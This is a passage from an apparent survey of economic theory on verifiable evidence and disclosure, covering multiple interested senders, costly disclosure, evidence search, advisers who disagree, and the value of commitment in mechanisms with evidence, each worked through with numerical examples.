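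The damage is limited if no project's payoff can be negative, because the agent's equilibrium payoff is then at least half of the best project's average. To prove this for an agent who chooses one project with certainty, let F be the average of the chosen project, G the average of the best one, and s the estimate after silence.

1. The agent prefers the chosen project, so the average of "result or s, whichever is higher" is at least as high under it as under the best project. Under the best project, that average is at least G.
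2. Under the chosen project, the same average is at most F + s, because the higher of two numbers that aren't negative can't exceed their sum.
3. Silence is never good news in equilibrium, so s is at most F.

Together these give 2F ≥ G, so F is at least half of G. The bound is tight, because there are examples where F is arbitrarily close to half of G. If proof arrives one time in ten, for instance, an agent may choose a one-in-ten chance of 10, worth 1 on average, over a guaranteed 1.81.

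If the agent puts a weight of α on the true result and the rest on the observer's estimate, the worst case rises from a half to (1 + √α)/2 of the best average. With a weight of a quarter, the agent gets at least 75 per cent. The distortion arises only when the agent sometimes has proof. If proof never arrives, silence is uninformative, and if it always arrives, the agent cannot hide a bad result by staying silent. In both cases, an agent who cares at all about the true result chooses the best project.

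Projects also differ in how much evidence they produce. Suppose that one project always yields 4 but never produces evidence, while another yields 2 or 0 with equal chance and always produces evidence. If the observer expects the second project, they take silence to mean a result of 0, so an agent who cares only about the observer's estimate gains nothing by switching to the first. The agent stays with the second project, which yields 1 on average. When projects differ in this way, the agent's choice is not guaranteed to yield even half the best available average, and almost all of that average can be lost.

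If only a rival can get proof of the results, the agent becomes too cautious, because the rival will disclose failures and hide successes, as a politician's challenger would. In one equilibrium that Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, the agent takes a small certain payoff over an even chance of 100 or 0. The observer expects the small payoff, so if the agent gambled, the rival would reveal a 0 and hide a 100. But if the agent and the rival are equally likely to have proof, the agent's reasons to gamble and to be cautious cancel out, and the agent chooses the best project.

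## Several interested parties informing one decision maker

Lawyers in court, lobbyists before a legislature and rival firms before a regulator all try to persuade the same decision maker, and each would expose what the others hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that a decision maker learns more from several interested parties than from one, in settings where the parties can prove what they say. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker understands the subject and knows what each party wants, because the decision maker's scepticism already makes a single party disclose everything. A decision maker without that knowledge needs help, but extra parties do not generally provide it unless their interests conflict.

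### A naive decision maker

Suppose the panel that sets Lena's salary takes every disclosure at face value, treating each value she has not ruled out as equally likely and offering the average. If Lena is worth 1, she proves that she is worth "1, 3 or 4" and gets 2.67. If she is worth 2, she proves "2 or 4" and gets 3, and if she is worth 3, she proves "3 or 4" and gets 3.5. The panel pays an average of 3.29 for candidates who are worth an average of 2.5.

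Hugh from the finance department also knows Lena's worth and can prove any true fact about it, but he wants her paid as little as possible. If the panel were going to offer too much, Hugh would prove her exact worth, and if it were going to offer too little, Lena would. The panel therefore pays the right salary without needing to be sceptical. A former manager who wanted Lena to be paid well would not have the same effect, because neither he nor Lena would gain by correcting an offer that was too high.

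The argument needs four assumptions:

- Every agent knows the truth.
- Every agent can prove any true fact about it.
- The decision maker, however naive, accepts a complete proof and acts on it.
- Whatever mistake the decision maker might make, at least one agent would prefer the decision that a fully informed person would make.

No equilibrium leads to a mistaken decision, because the agent who preferred the right decision would prove the truth instead. This also holds for yes-or-no decisions, where unraveling often fails. For example, if Lena were the only interested party and the salary were fixed at 2.2, she could stay silent and get the job whatever she was worth. If Hugh wants the post left empty, he proves that she is worth 1 or 2 whenever that is true, and the panel's average gain rises from 0.30 to 0.65.

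### Two lawyers and one piece of evidence

Hugh could prove everything, but Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that very limited evidence can be enough for the decision maker to learn the whole truth when the speakers' interests conflict. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with two lawyers arguing over damages. The claimant's lawyer wants a high figure and the defendant's lawyer a low one. Both know the true figure, but only the defendant's lawyer has evidence. For each wrong figure, that lawyer has one item that disproves that figure and nothing else, and there is time to show only one item. Normality fails because all the items together would prove the true figure, but no single item does.

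The hearing has three steps.

1. The claimant's lawyer names a figure.
2. The defendant's lawyer, having heard it, shows one item of evidence and names a figure too.
3. The judge accepts the claimant's figure unless the evidence disproves it. If it does, the judge accepts the defendant's figure.

Suppose the figure could be anything from 1 to 10, in tens of thousands of pounds, and the truth is 6. If the claimant's lawyer says 6, no evidence can disprove it, and the judge awards 6. If the claimant's lawyer gives a wrong figure, such as 8 or 4, the defendant's lawyer disproves it and says 1, and the judge awards 1. The claimant's lawyer therefore tells the truth, and the defendant's lawyer never gets a chance to mislead the judge.

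One weak item is enough because the claimant's lawyer has already said which figure the item needs to disprove. Without that claim, the defendant's lawyer would always show the item that led to the lowest award, except in the one case where the truth made that item unavailable, so the judge could at best tell one figure apart from the other nine.

The rule works even if the judge does not know the range of possible figures or which lawyer wants the higher one, but the claimant's lawyer must know the true figure exactly. If that lawyer thought 6 and 7 equally likely, any claim would be wrong at least half the time, and the defendant's lawyer could then have the award cut to 1. A judge who expected such honest mistakes would have no reason to believe the defendant's figure after a refutation, so the rule would no longer work.

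### When every agent discloses everything

In many groups, each person knows something different, so nobody can correct anyone else. In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) asked when everyone will still disclose everything. They extended Milgrom's sceptical beliefs to many agents. Whatever evidence an agent shows, the others must be able to attribute it to a type that could have shown it and that no other type able to show it would want to be mistaken for. Each type must also have some evidence that the others would attribute to that type.

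To state this formally, let Uᵢ(s | t) be the payoff that agent i expects when i's true type is t, everyone believes that it is s, and all the other agents reveal their types. An equilibrium in which everybody reveals their type, and in which people attribute any unexpected disclosure to a single type, exists exactly when two conditions hold for every agent i:

1. Every event E that agent i can prove contains a type s such that Uᵢ(s | t) ≤ Uᵢ(t | t) for all t in E.
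2. Each type t can prove an event in which t itself meets the requirement for s, and no two types rely on the same event.

The second condition ensures that each type has a disclosure that identifies it, and that no other type able to make that disclosure would gain from it. The first ensures that any other disclosure leads people to a belief that gives the agent no more than the truth would. In the salary example, U(s | t) is s, so the lowest type in each event meets the requirement.

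The first condition fails when the decision maker does not know what an agent wants. Suppose Omar can prove whether a candidate is good or bad, but the panel cannot tell whether he wants the candidate hired. If the panel takes his silence to mean "bad", he will hide good news about candidates he dislikes. If it takes silence to mean "good", he will hide bad news about candidates he likes. The judge in the damages case did not need to know the lawyers' motives because the lawyers knew the same facts and one could answer the other. When each agent has separate facts, the decision maker needs to know what each of them wants. The theorem also covers agents who act on the information themselves, such as the voters in Hagenbach and colleagues' example, who deliberate before voting.

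### Evidence that may be missing

When agents may have no evidence, what a second agent changes depends on whether the two might hold the same evidence.

Suppose again that Lena's worth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that she has a file proving it with probability ½. On her own, she hides the file if it shows less than 0.41. Now suppose that Hugh independently has a copy with probability ½. If both stay silent, Lena may be hiding a low figure or Hugh a high one, and the panel estimates 0.5. Lena therefore hides anything below 0.5. Hugh, who on his own would show anything below 0.59, now shows only figures below 0.5. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove that opponents who may hold the same evidence always disclose less than each would alone.

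The panel still gains here because Hugh reveals low figures that Lena would have hidden. Its average squared error falls from 0.057 to 0.042. If Hugh rarely had a copy, though, figures just above 0.41 would come out less often than with Lena alone. An ally with a copy has the opposite effect on Lena. If her former manager also wanted her paid well and had a copy with probability ½, the salary for silence would fall to 0.33 and both would disclose more.

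Often two agents hold separate evidence, meaning that once the truth is fixed, what one has found doesn't help predict what the other has found. If each agent's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the decision maker's belief, and disclosing and hiding evidence are both free, Kartik and colleagues find that neither agent changes what the other discloses. Each chooses between disclosure and silence based on which leaves the better impression, whatever the other agent adds. The decision maker gets the same evidence from each agent as they would from that agent alone, and so more in total.

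### When showing or hiding evidence is expensive

This changes once disclosure has a cost. The reason is a result about beliefs from *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019). When two people start from different beliefs, each expects new evidence, on average, to bring the other's belief closer to their own, and expects more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

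Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a factory polluted a river, and a residents' group wants the judge to believe that it did. The group has evidence 80 per cent of the time. When it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that the evidence is conclusive. Otherwise the evidence is only suggestive, and would make the judge 70 per cent sure either that the factory polluted the river or that it did not. For the group, showing evidence is as bad as a fall of 36 percentage points in the judge's belief that the factory polluted the river.

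When the group is the only party, it discloses suggestive evidence of pollution, because disclosing is worth 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34 and silence would leave the judge at 0.31. Now the factory also takes part, with its own evidence and the same costs. If both sides disclosed as much as they would alone, a group that withheld suggestive evidence would expect the judge to end up at 0.38 on average, because the factory's disclosure or silence would tend to correct the judge's mistake. Since 0.38 exceeds 0.34, the group withholds the evidence. The factory reasons the same way, and in the only equilibrium both sides disclose only conclusive proof. The judge's average squared error is higher with two opposed parties (0.1900) than with one (0.1864).

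Lowering the cost of disclosure can increase the judge's error. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the factory discloses nothing, even when it has conclusive proof of its innocence, because it expects silence to leave the judge's belief in its guilt at only 0.37. The residents then disclose as if they were the only party, and the judge's error is 0.1864. At a cost of 0.36, the factory's proof becomes worth showing, the residents hold back their suggestive evidence, and the error rises to 0.1900.

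The losses in this example are small, and they do not come from free riding, since the two sides want opposite results. The losses become gains when agents pay for hiding evidence rather than for disclosing it. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. An agent who risks such a penalty hides evidence only if it is worse than what the decision maker will infer from silence. That agent expects other people's evidence to make the decision maker's belief less favourable, so hiding becomes less attractive as others disclose more. Kartik and colleagues show that the decision maker always gains from additional agents when hiding is costly.

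### Evidence that somebody has to find

So far the agents have received their evidence without effort. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), they first decide how hard to look for it, and here too a second agent can lead the first to search less.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new medicine has a 1/2 chance of working. Its manufacturer searches for conclusive evidence, finds it half the time, and shows it only if the medicine works. If the manufacturer shows nothing, the regulator lowers the probability to 1/3. Showing proof that the medicine works therefore raises the probability by 0.67 compared with staying silent.

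If a rival firm searches just as hard for proof that the medicine does not work, silence from both firms leaves the regulator's belief at ½. When the medicine works, the rival has nothing to show, so the manufacturer's proof raises that belief by only 0.50. An ally reduces this gain further. If a distributor of the same medicine searches as hard as the manufacturer and finds proof half the time, the regulator's belief will average 0.60 even if the manufacturer finds nothing, so the manufacturer's proof adds 0.40.

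In both cases the manufacturer has less reason to search. Suppose that searching hard enough to find evidence with probability e lowers a firm's payoff by e²/3, measured in the same units as the regulator's belief. The manufacturer chooses a probability of 50 per cent on its own, and each firm chooses 37.5 per cent when the rival is present. The regulator still does slightly better with two firms, with an average squared error of 0.156 instead of 0.167. If competition had cut each firm's probability to less than a third, the regulator would have done better with the manufacturer alone. Kartik and colleagues show that adding experts, whether allies or opponents, can leave the decision maker worse off in this way, so a few well-informed experts can be better than many poorly informed ones. Their result depends on payoffs that are proportional to the decision maker's belief.

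Forcing the manufacturer to publish everything would not solve this. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that a party who must reveal whatever it finds has no reason to look. The regulator's belief would average ½ whether or not the manufacturer searched. The freedom to hide bad results makes searching worthwhile, and it can leave the decision maker better informed.

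### Advisers who disagree

Lawyers and manufacturers want a particular result whatever the truth is. Omar, in an earlier example, wanted Lena's salary to match her worth, but his estimate of her worth was higher than Ines's. Che and Kartik (2008) study this kind of disagreement in *Opinions as Incentives*. They ask which single adviser a decision maker should choose when the adviser has to look for evidence.

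Suppose Ines expects Lena to be worth 3 and Omar expects 4, in tens of thousands of pounds, and both think her true worth varies around their figure with a variance of 1. Omar can try to get a test score, which equals her worth plus an error that also has a variance of 1. After seeing a score, each moves their estimate halfway to it, so their disagreement shrinks from 1 to ½.

If Ines thinks Omar gets a score half the time, she offers about 2.85 when he reports nothing, since he may be hiding a low one. He hides scores between about 0.7 and 2.7. If the score is 2, for example, Omar thinks Lena is worth 3, but Ines would offer only 2.5 if she saw it, so he reports nothing and she offers 2.85. He shows a score of 0, because then even he thinks 2.85 is too much.

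An adviser who shared Ines's expectations would hide nothing. But Omar has three reasons to search, and that adviser has only one. Measured as a reduction in the squared error that the adviser expects in the offer, the benefits of finding a score are:

| Reason to search | Adviser who agrees with Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Learning more about Lena's worth | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moving Ines towards his own view | 0 | 0.75 |
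| Avoiding the suspicion that follows silence | 0 | At least 0.31 |

Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better for the decision maker than none, because a very small difference of opinion makes the adviser work harder but leads to almost no hiding of evidence. If the adviser's effort were fixed, the best adviser would be one who agreed completely with the decision maker. Letting Omar set the salary himself would remove both of his additional reasons to search, since he would have nobody to persuade.

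A difference in preferences does not work as well. An adviser who likes generous salaries hides low scores much as Omar does, but does not expect the evidence to persuade Ines. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, a small bias makes the decision maker worse off, and only a large one helps. A difference in preferences can also cancel out a difference in opinion. Someone who expects Lena to be worth 4 but likes to pay half a unit less than people are worth would want exactly Ines's offer after any score. That adviser would hide nothing, and would have more reason to search than one who agreed with her from the start.

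Disagreement can also help when the adviser already has the evidence and dislikes appearing to disagree. In *Disliking to disagree*, Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026) find that the listener then learns more from advisers whose expectations are further from the listener's own.

Omar and the manufacturer both expect evidence to correct a decision maker who is wrong. Omar is the only source, so this expectation leads him to search harder. The manufacturer searches less because it can rely on other firms to provide some of the evidence.

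### What a second agent changes

How a second agent affects the first depends on who holds the evidence, whether the agents already have it and whether their interests conflict. In the table, an opponent wants the opposite result from the first agent, and an ally wants the same one. The rows on separate evidence assume that the agents' payoffs are proportional to the decision maker's belief.

| Who holds the evidence | Already in hand? | Adding an opponent | Adding an ally |
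|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the whole truth and can prove it | Yes | Even a naive decision maker learns the truth | A naive decision maker learns nothing more |
| Either may have a copy of the same file | Yes | Each discloses less | Each discloses more |
| Each may have separate evidence, free to show or hide | Yes | Each discloses the same | Each discloses the same |
| Each may have separate evidence, expensive to show | Yes | Each discloses less | Each discloses less |
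| Each may have separate evidence, expensive to hide | Yes | Each discloses more | Each discloses more |
| Each has to search for separate evidence | No | Each searches less | Each searches less |

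## Rules announced in advance that reward evidence

In the models so far, the decision maker sees the evidence and then chooses whatever seems best. A decision maker can instead announce beforehand a binding rule for how they will respond to each disclosure. Economists call the rule a mechanism and the ability to bind oneself to it commitment. Commitment might help because people can then believe some promises that the decision maker would later want to break, such as a generous reward for bad news.

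In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) use the example of a dean setting a professor's salary. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth $60,000 on average. A quarter have a letter accepting their latest paper and are worth $90,000. The last quarter have a letter rejecting it and are worth $30,000. The dean wants the salary to match the professor's value, and the professor wants the highest salary possible.

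Without a binding rule, professors show acceptance letters and get 90, but hide rejection letters. Those who show no letter are worth (½ × 60 + ¼ × 30) / ¾ = 50 on average, so the dean pays them 50, as in Dye's model of missing evidence. Professors with a rejection letter get 20 more than they are worth, and those without a letter get 10 less. Whether the dean could do better with a rule depends on which rules would work.

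### Which rules are possible

The dean could use any procedure, including interviews, several rounds of questions and requests for documents. But under normality, a result called the revelation principle means the dean only has to consider rules that ask the professor to report their type truthfully and show their maximal evidence, and that make it in the professor's interest to do so.

Any complicated procedure can be replaced with a rule under which the agent states a type and the decision maker carries out that type's best strategy on the agent's behalf. The agent can't gain by stating a false type, because acting like that type would then have been a better strategy in the original procedure. Asking for maximal evidence does no harm, since every type can present its own, and it leaves as few types as possible able to imitate the one the agent claims to be. Ben-Porath and colleagues trace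 versions of this principle to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont in 1986, Bull and Watson, and Raymond Deneckere and Sergei Severinov in 2008.

Suppose the decision maker wants to give type t the outcome f(t), and let u(f(s), t) be what type t would expect to gain from the outcome meant for type s. Some rule achieves this exactly when two conditions hold:

1. If type t can show type s's maximal evidence, then u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(s), t).
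2. For every disclosure that is not any type's maximal evidence, there is a penalty that no type able to make that disclosure would prefer to its own outcome.

In the dean's case, a professor without a letter can only show nothing, which professors with letters can also do by hiding them. Nobody can show a letter they don't have, so the dean only has to pay professors with letters at least as much as those without. If letters didn't exist, every type could imitate every other, and the dean would have to pay everyone the average of 60.

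The remaining constraint still limits the dean, who would like to pay 30 to professors with a rejection letter and 60 to those without. Professors with letters would then hide them. To get them to show their letters, the dean must pay them at least as much as the others, although they are worth less. The dean does best to pay both groups 50, so the best binding rule gives everybody the salary they would have had without a binding rule.

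Penalties are easy to find when everyone wants more money, because the dean can pay nothing to anyone who doesn't show the evidence they claim to have. They are harder to find when people want different things. Omar, whose wishes the panel didn't know, will reveal that a candidate he likes is bad only if the panel always rejects when he stays silent, and that a candidate he dislikes is good only if it always hires when he stays silent. No hiring rule can do both, so committing to a rule in advance doesn't solve the panel's problem, though a large enough fine for withholding evidence would.

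### Asking for evidence at random

When normality fails, the decision maker may need to hear the agent's report before choosing which evidence to ask for. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with three types of agent, each with time to show only one document. One type holds only document m1, another holds only m2, and the third holds both. The decision maker wants to pay $1 to the type with both documents and nothing to the others. Paying any agent who shows m1 would also reward the type who holds only m1, and paying for m2 has the same problem.

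Under one rule that works, an agent who reports having one document gets nothing. If an agent reports having both, the decision maker tosses a coin to choose which one to ask for, pays $1 if the agent shows it and charges a $10 fine otherwise. An agent with one document who claimed to have both would lose $4.50 on average. Only an agent with both therefore makes the claim, so the claim proves more than any single document could. An audition panel with time for one piece could use the same method by asking pianists what they can play and then choosing the piece for them.

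In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) were the first to recognise the value of random requests, which they studied without fines. In one of their examples, a lawyer says that the two witnesses against a client contradict each other. The judge wants to release the client only if this is true, but has time to investigate just one witness. Suppose that each witness gave one of ten accounts and that all 100 combinations are equally likely. The witnesses agree in ten of them, so a judge who always released the client would be wrong in those ten.

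A rule that doesn't involve chance can do only slightly better. For instance, if the judge releases the client whenever the lawyer can point to a witness who didn't give account 1, the judge is wrong in nine cases. Suppose instead that the lawyer has to say what both witnesses said, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which one to investigate. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to lie about one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time, so the judge is wrong in five cases on average.

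No rule can do better than choosing the witness by a coin toss. Suppose the lawyer truthfully says that the witnesses gave accounts 1 and 2. The same claim would be half true if both had given account 1, or if both had given account 2. Whichever witness the judge investigates, the judge must either reject the true claim or also accept it in one of the two cases where it is false. The chances of a mistake in the three cases therefore add up to at least one. With the coin, the chance is 0 when the claim is true and ½ in each of the other two cases.

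Glazer and Rubinstein also show that when there are two facts and the listener can check one, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share d of all claims are justified, rejecting every claim is wrong with probability d, and the coin rule is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2. The smaller of these probabilities is at most 1/3.

Chance helps the judge because the judge picks which witness to investigate. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) prove in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* that the listener doesn't need chance if the speaker picks what to show. Suppose a rule accepts some statements with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If most of the speakers who rely on the statements with the lowest such probability deserve acceptance, the listener does at least as well by raising that probability to the next higher one the rule uses. Otherwise the listener does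 at least as well by rejecting those statements outright. Repeating this removes all the intermediate probabilities.

One example has five facts, numbered 1 to 5, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener should accept the speaker's case only if at least three facts support it, but the speaker can show only two. A listener who accepts any two supportive facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. A listener who accepts only neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3, is wrong in 5. The listener does better still by dividing the facts into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and accepting only a pair from the same group. Any speaker with three supportive facts has such a pair, so the listener is wrong only in the 4 cases where exactly two facts are supportive and both are in the same group.

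A listener who uses this rule has no reason to break it later. A speaker who shows facts 1 and 4 presumably has no pair from the same group, or they would have shown it. They must therefore have fewer than three supportive facts, so the listener is right to reject them. Glazer and Rubinstein show in both papers that this is general in their settings. The speaker has a best strategy that makes it optimal for the listener to follow the best rule, even without being bound to it.

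### What commitment is worth

Outside yes-or-no decisions, the value of commitment depends on what the decision maker wants. Ben-Porath and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent's type is a number from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 has probability 2/1001 and can't prove anything. Each of the other types has probability 1/1001 and can prove its number. The decision maker names a number, and the agent wants that number to be as high as possible.

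Suppose the decision maker gains only by naming exactly the right number. Type 1,000 is always silent and is twice as likely as any other type, so without commitment the best guess after silence is 1,000. Everybody then stays silent, and the decision maker is right with probability 2/1001. A decision maker who commits to naming 0 after silence gets types 1 to 999 to prove their numbers, and is right with probability 999/1001. The rule has to be binding because only type 1,000 stays silent under it, so after silence the decision maker would rather name 1,000 than 0.

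Now suppose the decision maker wants to minimise the average squared error. Naming 0 after silence gives an error of about 1,998, all of it from type 1,000. Naming 1 reduces that error and adds none for type 1. Naming 2 is better still, because although type 1 then stays silent, its squared error of 1 is tiny next to the improvement for type 1,000. The decision maker should keep raising the number until it equals the average of everyone who stays silent. This happens when types 1 to 61 and type 1,000 are silent, and the average is (1,891 + 2 × 1,000) / 63, or about 61.8. The average squared error is then about 1,835.

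A decision maker without commitment would also choose 61.8, since it is the best response to silence and the cutoff in Dye's model. Commitment therefore adds nothing under squared error. It matters in the other case because a nearly right guess is worth no more than a completely wrong one.

### Evidence games

Hart and colleagues' main theorem covers models like the dean's, which they call evidence games. They show that the best binding rule and the equilibrium without commitment give every type the same reward, under these assumptions:

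- Every type of agent wants as high a reward as possible.
- Whatever mixture of types the decision maker might face, their payoff rises with the reward up to a single best level and then falls. This holds for squared error but not for the exact guess, where the payoff jumps at the number of each possible type.
- Every type can show all its evidence. Also, if type A can imitate type B and type B can imitate type C, then type A can imitate type C. Green and Laffont had shown that under these conditions a decision maker can rely on truthful reports whatever people's preferences are.
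- Agents lean towards the truth. An agent who would get the same reward either way shows everything, and there is a tiny chance that any agent shows everything regardless.

The reasoning is the same as for the dean. In equilibrium, agents imitate only types that are worth more than they are. A rule could separate imitators from the types they imitate only by giving the imitators larger rewards, even though they are worth less. Elif Osun and a co-author have tested the theorem's prediction in a laboratory experiment.

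The assumption about truth matters because some models also have a worse equilibrium. Suppose that 20 per cent of professors have only an acceptance letter and are worth 102, and 5 per cent have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. The rest are as before. In one equilibrium nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60, because the dean suspects that anyone who shows an acceptance letter is hiding a rejection. Hart and colleagues rule this out because a professor who had only an acceptance letter and accidentally showed everything would be worth 102. The dean should therefore pay 102 for the letter, and then others would show theirs. A dean who was still stuck in the bad equilibrium would gain from commitment, because professors would show their acceptance letters if the dean announced a salary of 90 for them.

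Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not count a defendant's silence as evidence against the defendant. They argue that the law should allow this, because the best binding rule treats silence just as a rational observer would. Their conclusion follows if the only aim is an accurate verdict and the defendant's only choice is which evidence to show. The argument leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure during questioning.

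### A general condition

In another 2025 paper, *When Does Commitment Not Have Value?*, Ben-Porath and colleagues give a condition that covers the results of both Glazer and Rubinstein and Hart and colleagues. The agent may have several equally good responses to the best binding rule. If all of them give the decision maker the same payoff, an equilibrium without commitment gives the decision maker that payoff too. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, proves a more general version. When the agent has a finite number of strategies, the argument runs as follows. Let V be the decision maker's payoff under the best rule.

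1. Consider only rules very close to the best one. Any best response to one of these is also a best response to the best rule, so against the best rule it gives the decision maker V.
2. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a nearby rule and a response by the agent such that each is the best reply to the other, as long as the decision maker considers only nearby rules.
3. With this pair, the decision maker gets at least V, because they could have chosen the best rule instead. They can't get more than V, because no binding rule achieves more.
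4. If some distant rule did better against the agent's response, then so would a small step towards it. No nearby rule does better, so no distant one does, and the pair is an equilibrium.

The condition always holds for yes-or-no decisions in which no type is indifferent. All of a type's best responses give it the highest possible chance of the decision it wants, so the decision maker faces the same chances whichever one the type picks. The condition also holds when the best rule involves no randomness and each type either always wants a higher action or always wants a lower one. In *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment*, Vohra, Espinosa and Ray (2021) make a related assumption, that the decision maker's payoff depends only on the agent's type and payoff. When the agent is indifferent between two responses, the decision maker is then indifferent too.

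The exact-guess example fails the test. After silence, the decision maker does slightly better by naming 1,000 one time in a thousand and 0 otherwise than by always naming 0. Type 1 then expects 1 from either silence or proof, so it is indifferent between them. The decision maker prefers proof, because they guess type 1 correctly only if it proves its number.

### When commitment helps

Commitment can be valuable when types want different things. Hart and colleagues give an example with two equally likely types of professor. One has no letter and is worth 60, and the other has a rejection letter and is worth 30. The professor with the letter wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, a dean who paid 60 for silence and 30 for the letter would never see the letter, since 60 is closer to 50 than 30 is. The dean therefore pays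 both 45 and is wrong by 15 each time. A dean with commitment can offer 30 for the letter and 75 for silence. The professor with the letter now prefers to show it, and the dean is wrong by 15 only for the other one. The rule has to bind the dean, because once silence reveals that a professor has no letter, the dean would rather pay 60.

Agents who all want more can still differ in how they feel about risk. Hancart gives an example, to which we add numbers. A panel assigns candidates to grade 1, 2 or 3. All candidates can show a CV, and 60 per cent can instead show a document that the others lack. The panel's payoffs from grades 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 5 for candidates without the document, and 1, −0.25 and −1 for those with it. Candidates with the document value the grades at 0, 0.75 and 1, so they prefer a certain grade 2 to a gamble between grades 1 and 3 if the chance of grade 3 is below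 75 per cent.

If the panel hasn't committed to a rule, it gives grade 1 to anyone who shows the document, so candidates hide it whenever the CV would get them more. The panel can then do no better than give everyone grade 2, for an average payoff of 1.45. With commitment, it can offer grade 2 for the document and a 75 per cent chance of grade 3, with a 25 per cent chance of grade 1, for a CV alone. Candidates with the document are now willing to show it, and the panel's average payoff rises to 1.55. If the panel made the gamble even slightly more attractive, these candidates would all switch to the CV, and the panel's payoff would drop abruptly to about 1.4. Hancart shows that, with a finite number of strategies, commitment can help only if the decision maker's payoff jumps like this near the best rule.

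An agent may also be able to influence their own value. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, considers a funding agency and a regional government that makes a risky investment before applying. Suppose the project costs the agency 50 million and the government can choose any gamble worth 40 million on average, with outcomes between 0 and 100 million. If the agency funds everything worth at least 50 million, and risk costs the government little, the government chooses an 80 per cent chance of exactly 50 million and otherwise gets 0, so the agency gains nothing. If the agency commits in advance to a minimum of 80 million, the government chooses an even chance of 80 million or 0, and the agency gains 15 million on average.

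The agency must then turn down a project worth 60, even though it would want to fund such a project if it saw one. Preusser finds that the best rule always includes such refusals, and sometimes also promises to accept projects that turn out very badly. Riskier investments cost the agent more, so without that promise the agent might not make them. If the decision maker can't commit to a rule in advance, it typically does no better than it would by deciding without evidence.

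Finally, the decision maker may be the one who pays for evidence, by checking what agents say. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, point out that under their best rule the checks never catch anyone lying. A decision maker who isn't bound by the rule would therefore skip the checks to save money, and agents who expected this would start to lie. Preusser also cites a 2020 paper by Silva in which commitment is valuable because the agent's evidence is imperfect.

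## Decisions that combine evidence from several agents

The binding rules so far mostly dealt with one agent at a time. Many decisions require comparing evidence from several people, as when a dean has one new post and several departments want it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman study such decisions in *Mechanisms with Evidence* (2019), assuming that the decision maker can't pay anyone and each agent has evidence only about themselves. They find that the problem splits into separate two-person problems, each much like setting Lena's salary.

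### One post and two departments

Suppose Astronomy and Botany both want the post. The value to the dean of giving it to each department is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two values are independent. Each department knows its own value. The probability that a department has a file proving its value is ½ for Astronomy and ¾ for Botany.

Each department can be treated as playing a separate game in which the dean only has to estimate that department's value, and the department wants the estimate to be as high as possible. This is again Dye's model of missing files. If a department shows no file, the dean estimates its value at 0.41 for Astronomy and 0.33 for Botany. Each department therefore shows a file only if it would lead to a higher estimate.

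When the departments compete with each other, the dean gives the post to the one with the higher estimate. Each still wants its own estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the other has shown, so both can behave exactly as they did in the separate games.

| Botany | Astronomy | The dean compares | Who gets the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows nothing | Shows nothing | 0.33 and 0.41 | Astronomy |
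| Proves 0.40 | Shows nothing | 0.40 and 0.41 | Astronomy |
| Proves 0.50 | Shows nothing | 0.50 and 0.41 | Botany |
| Proves 0.50 | Proves 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.60 | Astronomy |

Astronomy gets the post unless Botany proves more than 0.41, in which case the post goes to whichever department proves more. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favoured-agent rule. With any number of departments, the favoured one is the department the dean would estimate most highly if it stayed silent.

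No binding rule gives the dean a better result on average, for the same reason that none helped with the professors' letters. A department hiding a bad file would show it only if doing so won the post at least as often as staying silent, but the dean wants to see the file only to give that department the post less often. A good department with no file has nothing to show under any rule.

### Is the rule fair?

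Botany has reason to complain, because Astronomy gets the post 62.5 per cent of the time even though both departments are worth 0.5 on average. Botany can prove a value of 0.40 and still lose to Astronomy when Astronomy is hiding a file worth 0.05.

The dean could announce instead that any proof beats silence. Both departments would then show every file they had, and Botany would get the post 62.5 per cent of the time. So this rule isn't even-handed either, since it counts against Astronomy for something it can't help. It is also worse for the dean, whose average gain falls from 0.604 to 0.563, because a department with a file worth 0.05 would now beat one with no file and an average value of 0.5. (A coin toss would give the dean 0.5, and knowing both values would give 0.667.)

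A more serious worry is that the favoured-agent rule can give departments a reason to keep bad records. If Astronomy kept better records, so that it had a file slightly more often than Botany, the dean would favour Botany, and Astronomy's chance of the post would drop from 62.5 to about 37.5 per cent. The proof that the rule is optimal does not account for this incentive, because the model takes each department's records as given.

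### What the general theorem covers

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove three things about the best rule:

- It needs no randomisation. The judge who tossed a coin to choose a witness needed one because there was time to investigate only one of them, whereas here every agent can show all their evidence.
- The dean doesn't need to be bound by it, since there is an equilibrium without commitment that has the same outcome.
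- Each agent's best choice is the same whatever the others say or show. The departments can speak in any order, and neither needs to know what evidence the other might have.

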